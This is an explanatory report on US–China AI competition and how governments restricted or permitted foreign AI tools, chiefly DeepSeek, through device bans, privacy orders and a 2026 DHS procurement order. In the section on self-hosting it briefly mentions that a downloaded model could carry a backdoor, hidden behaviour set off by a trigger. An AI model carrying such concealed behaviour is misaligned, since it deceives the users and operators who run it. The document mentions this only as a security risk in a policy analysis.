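# US–China competition in AI and the decision to adopt or restrict foreign AI tools

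## What counts as a foreign AI tool, and why China and the United States compete over it

A foreign AI tool is an AI app, online service or model developed by a company in another country. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is a foreign AI tool in France, India and China. DeepSeek, a chatbot from a company of the same name in Hangzhou, China, is a foreign AI tool in the United States. Governments decide whether their officials, companies and citizens may use such tools. Since DeepSeek suddenly became popular in January 2025, the rivalry between the United States and China has influenced those decisions.

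Whether an AI tool counts as foreign depends partly on the developer's nationality and partly on where the tool runs. A Chinese model can run on a server in China, in an American company's data centre or on a machine in the user's own office, and the user's exposure differs in each case.

### Four ways of using the same model

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs it. Some developers keep the file private and sell access, while others publish it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), defines an open-weight model as one whose core components anyone can download, run, study and modify. HAI also treats openness as a matter of degree. For example, some licences restrict commercial use of weights that anyone can download.

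People can use an open-weight model through the developer's app or API, a connection through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. They can also use a copy that a third party hosts, or self-host the model by downloading it and running it on computers they control. Some people further train or alter an existing model to make a derivative model, which sometimes has a new name and may be part of another company's product.

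| Way of use | Who receives the user's data | Who can change the model or switch it off | Can the user tell where it came from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Developer's API | The developer, and the company whose software sends the request | The developer | The company can; its customers often cannot |
| Third-party hosting | The host | The host | Only if the host names the model |
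| Self-hosting | Nobody outside, if the set-up is sound | The user | Yes, unless the file is a renamed derivative |
| Derivative model in another product | The product's maker, and whoever hosts the model | The product's maker or the host | Often not |

When people use the app, the developer's terms determine where their data goes. Mok reported in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* in early 2025 that DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' personal information on servers in China, and that its terms put disputes under Chinese law. That information could include prompts, uploaded files, chat history and keystrokes. A business that connects its software to a developer's API also sends its customers' text to that developer, but the customers may see only the business's brand.

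When a third party hosts a model, users no longer depend on the developer to run it. DeepSeek, for example, cannot switch off the copies of its models hosted by two American companies, Perplexity and Microsoft. Perplexity added the models to its AI search service and told users that its copies, on servers in the United States and the European Union, were "completely independent of China". Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 model in its cloud catalogue after running its own safety tests.

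Self-hosting gives the user the most control, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* lists low cost and the freedom to customise among its attractions. However, large models need a lot of memory. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. That is far more than a laptop holds, so people at home usually run much smaller versions. Self-hosting keeps the data in the building, but the model itself could still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

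An AI model's origin is hardest to see when the model is a component of another product. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee in April that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A traveller who asks the agent about a refund has little reason to suspect that a Chinese model drafted the answer. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) reports that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, also uses Chinese models in its systems.

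Not every Chinese model offers all these routes. The Shanghai company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists it as proprietary, with MiniMax as the only provider. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) that the company had presented M4 as a leading competitor among open models. Until MiniMax publishes the weights, anyone who uses M4 must send data to MiniMax.

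### DeepSeek and the market shock of January 2025

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI for trading. Liang had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. In December 2024, DeepSeek described V3, a general-purpose model, in a technical report. In January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Mok writes that R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on benchmarks at a price about 90% lower.

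DeepSeek's app topped Apple's chart of free apps in the United States and 51 other countries. On January 27, investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models, fell 17% (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #47*) and lost $589 billion in market value. Its shares rose about 9% the next day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

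Much of the alarm rested on the training cost of $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded the purchase of chips. Mok estimates that the 10,000 older A100 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned would alone have cost close to $80 million. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the whole investment could have passed $1 billion.

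These figures can all be right. DeepSeek's figure covers one successful training run, while its critics' figures include everything a company needs before it can attempt one. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American firm's budget for data centres therefore exaggerates the difference in cost. Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's number and still judged the engineering a significant achievement. Some also suspected that DeepSeek had saved money by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, in this case OpenAI's.

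Investors had also concluded that if a laboratory with few chips could reach the frontier, demand for Nvidia's products would fall. The Center for AI Safety disagreed. Turning V3 into R1 took little computing power because V3 already existed and OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Reasoning models also improve with more training and more computing time for each answer, so a company with more chips can still achieve better results. American spending since then has supported the Center's view.

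Several commentators, most prominently the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, called DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957, dismaying Americans who had taken their country's technical lead for granted. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted new federal money for science education. By comparing R1 to Sputnik, the commentators suggested that China had drawn close in a field the United States believed it dominated, and that Americans should respond with a national effort. President Trump similarly spoke of "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

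The comparison with Sputnik is loose. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already released, and on January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, which beat R1 on science and mathematics benchmarks. Unlike Sputnik, R1 was also available for anyone to download, including American companies, so Americans had to decide whether to use a rival's product.

### The rivalry and the gap in late 2026

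USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a contest over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades. The two countries have somewhat different goals. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general intelligence than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government, and that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for their own purposes. Each foreign user matters in a contest over adoption because developers who build on a country's models give its companies customers and influence. American companies also need the revenue to pay for their data centres.

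The two countries' AI industries also differ in structure. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier, the small group of the most capable models at a given time, and a changing group of dozens in China. Most leading American models are closed and earn their makers far more direct revenue, while Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) sets out five possible explanations, several of which may hold at once. The simplest is that the models cost much less to train than American ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see open release as a response to scarcity, since it helps to offset a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

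That shortage is severe. Cheung and Wang reported in August 2026 that leading Chinese founders estimated their country was roughly two years behind the United States in computing power. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the leading Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

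US export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting computing power abroad. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that a release would take twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

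The gap in capability is smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In an April evaluation, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* does not dispute the lag, but argues that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap and that the centre probably has a political agenda.

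Single tests can give a very different impression. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that visitors see), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had nearly erased the American lead. British and American government testers then tried it on hacking tasks, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

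An average score depends just as much on the choice of tests. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several parts of its index and moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points, up from three on the previous version. Private questions are harder to train for, and the new index also gives weight to long scientific tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best American model 63%. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on a test of work in a computer terminal. In December MiniMax M4 scored 47 on the index. IT之家 reported that a MiniMax manager promised the model's successor would narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but would not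 promise that it would overtake the Claude model.

For a government deciding how its people may use Chinese AI, the October scores of models whose weights anyone could already download are more informative. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. So users who wanted a Chinese model without sending data to a Chinese company had to accept a considerably weaker one.

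The price advantage of Chinese models also has exceptions. Brookings says they offer about 90% of American capability at a fraction of the cost. MiniMax M4 averages $1.74 per task in the index, against $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task. Free weights still save money for users who run the model themselves.

### A ladder of decisions

Governments have more choices than a ban or an open door. In rising order of severity, a government can choose among these:

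1. Active promotion. The government buys the tool, pays others to adopt it or recommends it.
2. Permission. People may use the tool under the laws that apply to everything else. The government may add conditions, such as self-hosting for sensitive work. If every supplier must meet the same security or data requirements, the condition is an origin-neutral rule; if it falls on a supplier because of the developer's country, it is an origin-based restriction.
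3. A ban on official devices. Public employees may not use the tool on government phones and computers, while everyone else may. The administrative office of the US House of Representatives took a step of this kind early in 2025, when it told congressional offices that DeepSeek was unauthorised for official use.
4. A procurement ban. Agencies may not buy the tool, and the rule may reach the products of their contractors. In the United States a FASCSA order, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can bar a supplier from federal purchases or remove its products from federal systems.
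5. A ban for the whole market. Nobody may offer the tool in the country, and app stores and hosts must drop it.

The severity of a measure is a poor guide to how much use it prevents, because each measure covers some ways of using a tool and misses others. A device ban that names DeepSeek's app stops an official from typing a memo into it, but does not cover a Chinese model inside software that the official's agency has bought. A procurement ban can catch that model only if the vendor knows what its product contains and discloses it. Even a market-wide ban cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A measure against one company also leaves buyers free to turn to dozens of other Chinese developers, which is one reason some governments consider rules that cover all developers from a particular country.

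The exporting country can also limit which AI tools are available abroad. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which Chinese companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China. Foreign governments could then choose only among the Chinese models that Beijing had allowed to be exported.

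## How governments reacted to DeepSeek, from January 2025 to December 2026

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek barred it from official devices but left the public free to use it. Within about three weeks of R1's release, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and three US states had done so. Italy and South Korea also acted against DeepSeek's public app. Some US federal departments issued their own warnings and bans in early 2025, but no order covered all civilian agencies until July 2026.

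| Government and date | What it did | Step on the ladder | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 30, 2025 | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Close to a ban for the whole market | Copies hosted by other companies, and self-hosting |
| Texas, January 31, 2025 | The governor barred DeepSeek from government-issued devices | Official devices | Private use |
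| Taiwan, January 31 to February 3, 2025 | The government barred it from public bodies, state schools and critical infrastructure | Official devices, and some users outside government | Other private use |
| Australia, February 4, 2025 | The Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products | Official devices | Private use |
| New York, February 10, 2025 | The governor barred it from state-managed devices and networks | Official devices | Private use |
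| Virginia, February 11, 2025 | The governor barred it from state devices and networks | Official devices | Private use elsewhere |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Ministries blocked it on work computers, and DeepSeek halted new downloads until April 28 | Official devices, and a partial market ban for ten weeks | The website, and apps people already had |
| Czech Republic, July 9, 2025 | The cabinet barred the public administration from using DeepSeek's services | Official devices | Private use |
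| United States, July 24, 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them | Procurement ban | Private use |

### Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate. On January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

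The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, but the law also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante's order was addressed to DeepSeek as the collector of the data and did not outlaw the model, so it did not cover Italians who used R1 through Perplexity or on a home computer. Italy's competition authority later opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings.

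South Korea's defence, foreign and industry ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers in early February 2025. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) attributes the government restrictions to DeepSeek's data collection and possible leaks. On February 15, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy commission. In April the commission reported that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28.

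### Security bans in Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic

Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies on January 31, 2025, not to use DeepSeek, saying it was a Chinese product that sent data across borders and could leak information. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed a ban on February 3. The ban also covers state schools and operators of critical infrastructure, so it affects many people who are not usually considered officials.

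A day later the head of Australia's Home Affairs department issued a direction requiring federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from all government systems and devices and prevent anyone from reinstalling them. The minister, Tony Burke, called the government's approach "country-agnostic", meaning that it was based on risk rather than a company's country of origin. The direction named only DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but later that month the department issued a similar one against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software.

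The Czech cabinet acted five months later, on July 9, after the national cyber security agency warned that users' data was at risk because DeepSeek had to cooperate with the Chinese state. In May, the government had publicly blamed a hacking group linked to Chinese intelligence for a long intrusion into the foreign ministry's network.

### US states and federal departments

Texas was the first US state to ban DeepSeek. Governor Greg Abbott's ban of January 31, 2025, also covered the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and several share-trading apps, all with ties to China. New York followed on February 10 and Virginia on February 11.

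Virginia's Executive Order 46 covers more than government devices. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), it bars state employees from using DeepSeek on government-issued devices, contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. A visitor who opens the app on a private phone over a state office's Wi-Fi therefore breaks the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the governor's reasons, including data risks such as possible access by the Chinese government and unencrypted transmission. It also lists concerns about the model's behaviour, such as its failure to refuse harmful requests, which is a reason for caution but does not expose state records to China.

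All three governors restricted DeepSeek by name but not Alibaba's Qwen. Inside Global Tech reported that broader bills from lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas would have barred DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices, and that both bills were still under consideration in mid-February 2025.

Federal departments at first acted separately. On January 24, 2025, three days before the fall in technology shares, the US Navy warned its personnel by email not to use DeepSeek. NASA blocked it a week later, and in March Commerce Department bureaus told staff to keep it off government devices. A Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. The definition in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer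 or a company it owns. Because that definition is built around the application, it would probably have missed a DeepSeek model inside another company's software.

In December 2025 Congress passed a law against the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. A text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, describes how such a ban would work. The Director of National Intelligence would write standards for removing the application, and contractors who operate the systems would have to follow them. Agencies could still use DeepSeek for national security purposes and research if they limited the risk. The annual defence act passed the same month also required the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems.

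The next US defence act may add further measures. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) lists AI as a main subject of the House and Senate proposals on China. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

### How a FASCSA order comes about

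These measures left the civilian agencies that handle taxation, health, farming and most other federal business without a common rule. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order covering them under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

The act behind such orders has its roots in an earlier dispute over foreign software. In 2017 DHS told executive agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, and Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the 2018 act as an outgrowth of that directive. Congress wanted one deliberate procedure for judging suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) sets it out, and it runs roughly like this:

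1. Someone inside or outside the federal government refers a supplier or a product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body drawn from several agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information. It can recommend exclusion, which means that agencies may not buy the product, or removal, which means that they must take it out of their systems.
3. The recommendation goes to the official responsible for that part of government: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence agencies, or the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
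4. That official decides whether to issue an order. Once the order is out, the supplier has little recourse.

The procedure went unused for years. The first order, against the software company Acronis, took effect on July 11, 2025, and the Director of National Intelligence's office published it on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It has no end date and covers far fewer buyers than the DeepSeek order, because it applies only to contracts involving the intelligence agencies and certain highly classified systems.

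### What the DeepSeek order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, dated July 24, 2026. The public learned of it almost three months later, when DHS released a notice on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the notice the next day as document 2026-21447.

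*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account of the order's text. Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove existing products or ask for an exception. DHS encourages them to monitor their network traffic, log activity and control the flow of data out of the agency until the removal is complete. The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most closely held intelligence. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

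An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days "of the issuance of this order". The request must give a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission or a national interest, and describe any other safeguards the agency could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or refuses it in writing. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't make clear when the 60 days begin. The deadline was September 22, four weeks before publication, if they are counted from July 24, or December 19 if they are counted from October 20. The earlier deadline would not have hurt agencies that received the order in July, but a contractor that first read of the order in October would have been too late to help an agency prepare a request.

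DHS gave reasons for its order, though news reports disagreed about whether it had. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), introducing a BBC report, said that the department had not specified the threats. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted the notice's allegation that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". The notice's appendix reproduces the whole order, and Bot Mutiny quotes from a part of it headed "Summary of Risks from Source". Someone who read only the front of the notice could have missed the reasons.

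DHS gave general reasons. It wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad legal power to access private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts from officials or vendors could give Beijing useful intelligence. It added that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open an account, that outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app, and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes describe risks and mention no case in which China obtained federal data this way. A department can reasonably act before a leak occurs, but outsiders cannot judge from the public text how likely one was. The council may also have relied on evidence that remains secret.

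Most of these reasons apply to DeepSeek's own app and servers. If an agency self-hosts a DeepSeek model, only the concern about the model remains, but the order bars that use too. FASCSA lets officials judge a supplier as a source of risk, and a ban on everything from one supplier is simpler to enforce than a rule that depends on how each agency has installed the model.

### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

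The order also extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This phrase aims at the gap that device bans leave. DHS reportedly did not define it, and it could mean several things:

- The product sends requests to DeepSeek's API. Any reasonable reading covers this.
- The product contains a DeepSeek model that an American company hosts. The wording appears to cover this too, although the data stays in the United States.
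- The product contains a derivative model. Perplexity, for example, further trained R1 to remove Chinese censorship and published the result under the name R1 1776. The parameters came from DeepSeek, so a cautious contractor would assume that the order applies.
- The product contains another company's model that learned from DeepSeek's outputs by distillation. DeepSeek itself released versions of Meta's Llama trained in this way.
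- Programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the product's code, but the finished product contains no AI at all. Taken literally, "developed using" could include this, although none of DHS's concerns about prompts from officials would apply.

To settle these cases, an agency has to ask its vendors, who may have to ask their own suppliers. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. Compliance is likely to be uneven, because careful vendors may avoid anything connected with DeepSeek while others may keep selling products whose origin nobody has checked.

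The order applies to one supplier only, even though DHS's argument about Chinese law would apply to any developer with servers in China.

### China's reply

Beijing responded on the day of publication. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson went further, calling the order discriminatory, complaining that it ignored the consensus between the two countries' leaders, and threatening "all necessary measures" against actions that cause China substantive harm. Because the threat was conditional, it did not commit Beijing to act.

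Chinese analysts quoted by Zhang argued that the order would hurt American agencies more than DeepSeek. One of them, Ma Jihua, argued that Washington uses procurement bans and congressional investigations to raise the political risk for private American companies that build on Chinese models. Such measures could plausibly have that effect, since a software company that sells to both agencies and private customers may prefer to drop DeepSeek altogether rather than maintain two versions of a product. Ma still expected little change in worldwide adoption because anyone can download the models.

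Zhang supports this with figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of American companies' use of OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers choose models by price and performance, so they may be more likely to use cheap Chinese models than American businesses as a whole. The DHS order does not prevent them from continuing to use these models.

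### Four possible motives

A government could have restricted DeepSeek to enforce privacy law, prevent espionage, align itself with Washington or protect its own AI companies. Its behaviour is better evidence of its motive than its official statements, because ministers are more willing to admit to security concerns than to commercial ones. We would expect a regulator enforcing privacy law to treat American tools the same way and to lift its restrictions once DeepSeek complies. We would expect a government worried about espionage to focus on its own officials' use of DeepSeek and to restrict software from other hostile states too. If an ally is following Washington, we would expect it to act after Washington does. If a government is protecting its own companies, we would expect it to restrict the private market, where most of the customers are.

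Italy's action against DeepSeek is consistent with privacy enforcement, because its data protection authority, the Garante, had used the same power against OpenAI almost two years earlier. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. South Korea's privacy commission also behaved as a privacy regulator would, since downloads resumed once DeepSeek had changed its policy. However, privacy and espionage concerns overlap. European regulators object to data transfers to China partly because the Chinese state may read the data, and a company cannot remove that risk by changing its privacy policy.

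Fear of espionage fits the most cases. Taiwan, Australia, the Czech Republic and the American states all restricted officials' use of DeepSeek but left most private users alone. Within weeks, Australia treated a Russian company the same way, and US–China rivalry does not explain that decision. Taiwan and the Czech Republic also had their own reasons to fear Chinese intelligence, regardless of the US position.

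Some apparent bans on DeepSeek were really limits on chatbots in general. The best-known example is the US Navy's warning. A spokesperson explained that it was based on the Navy's existing policy on generative AI, which also kept ChatGPT and similar commercial tools out of official work. The email did mention concerns about the model's origin, so DeepSeek's nationality probably explains why the Navy issued a special reminder, but the underlying rule was older and applied to tools from any country. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices because either could expose confidential documents. Despite India's bitter rivalry with China and its 2020 ban on TikTok, its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

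It is harder to show that alignment with Washington explains the restrictions. Taiwan and Australia acted more than 17 months before the DHS order, so they cannot have been copying it, but they may have followed American warnings or acted on US intelligence shared with them.

The wish to protect domestic companies explains little of the reaction outside the United States. Australia and the Czech Republic had no chatbot of comparable reach to protect, and any customers DeepSeek lost there were likely to go to American companies. The motive is more credible in the United States. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, describes the DHS order as part of a contest for AI supremacy and links it to American companies' complaints about distillation. On September 8, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of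 extracting capabilities from American models on a huge scale. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite this accusation, but the omission proves little because the order is dated more than six weeks earlier.

Two other American decisions are hard to explain as simply shielding domestic companies from Chinese competition. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which would have restricted American exports to the company. According to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, which summarises a June 2026 Reuters report, the administration held back this listing and those of more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The DHS order came a month later and was milder, since it affected only what the government itself used.

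The administration also acted against Anthropic, a leading American developer. In a dispute over the company's safety standards, the Pentagon moved to label it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) observed in March that the Pentagon had not threatened Chinese rivals with similar treatment, although Congress had by then restricted DeepSeek on defence and intelligence systems. The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, relying on what Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* calls a broad reading of FASCSA. Officials can therefore use the act against an American company that resists their terms, as well as a Chinese company they suspect of exposing data.

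The rivalry therefore explains American decisions better than it explains those of other governments. It led Washington to target DeepSeek, but it also led the administration to delay or soften its response in order to keep relations with Beijing stable. Elsewhere, privacy law and fear of Chinese espionage are enough to explain most of the restrictions.

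## The case for restricting Chinese AI

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the select committee on China), set out the case for restricting Chinese AI in a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They had opened their investigation in April, saying in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that two American companies were threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models". Over seven months they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings.

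Their argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers answer to the Chinese state.
2. Cheap products that work well spread through the economy before Washington understands the risks.
3. Removing them later takes years and costs taxpayers billions.
4. Governments should therefore act early.

### Why the developer's country matters

The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of its developers, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest legal argument for this in *Red Lines* (2026). He explains that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and give the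 authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler accepts that practical friction slows the flow of technology from companies to the armed forces, but he argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the party. Anthropic, by contrast, could take its dispute with the Pentagon to a federal appeals court, although it lost there.

These laws allow Beijing to make demands of developers, but they aren't evidence that it has done so. Supporters of restrictions think the power is reason enough to act, because by the time a government has proof of spying, the data has already been taken. How much Beijing could gain depends on what the developer holds. An app's operator has its users' conversations, while a developer that has only published a model for others to run could help the state only through something it built into the model before release.

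Remler sorts the risks into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military power, hacking and biological weapons. The cognitive domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage. The economic-technological domain covers industrial dominance and other countries' dependence on Chinese suppliers. Each risk can reach the United States by two routes, which he calls vectors. In "state instrumentalization", the Communist Party uses AI directly, for instance in its armed forces. In "proliferation and dependency", Chinese systems spread abroad through free weights and low prices, which gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A rule about which tools Americans may use can affect only the second route, because the Chinese army will use Chinese models regardless.

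Remler also wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a policy based on the size of the American lead breeds complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. But none of his six recommendations is a ban. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and a report on the industry twice a year. When he wrote, in June 2026, the department had published three assessments, all weeks or months late. He also proposes public cybersecurity alerts, testing standards for cloud companies that host untrusted models, a classified testing programme and monthly meetings with allies. Someone can therefore fully accept the chairmen's first step and still think that the government's most urgent task is to learn more.

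### Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The chairmen go further than Remler because of what happened with Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later paid smaller carriers to "rip and replace" it, providing $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. The carriers' approved costs far exceeded that sum, and in December 2024, 12 years after the warning, Congress provided about $3 billion more. Together these make up the $5 billion programme that the chairmen cite.

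Their other example is DJI, a Chinese drone maker. Its cheap drones became standard equipment for police departments, farmers, surveyors, and power grid and pipeline operators. The federal government did not restrict new foreign-made models and components until December 2025, and owners could keep flying the drones they had. The chairmen write that in each case the warning came early and the response came "far too late."

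Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The buyer keeps the savings, but other people bear much of the risk. For example, rural carriers saved money on Huawei equipment that taxpayers later paid to remove. This is the best reason for the government to step in, because it holds even if every company chooses sensibly for itself.

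The chairmen believe AI could repeat the pattern in a form that is harder to trace, because no seller keeps a list of the people who download a model and build on it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairmen put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. They also point out that the public learned one of Cursor's main products was built on a Chinese model only because an independent developer identified the model.

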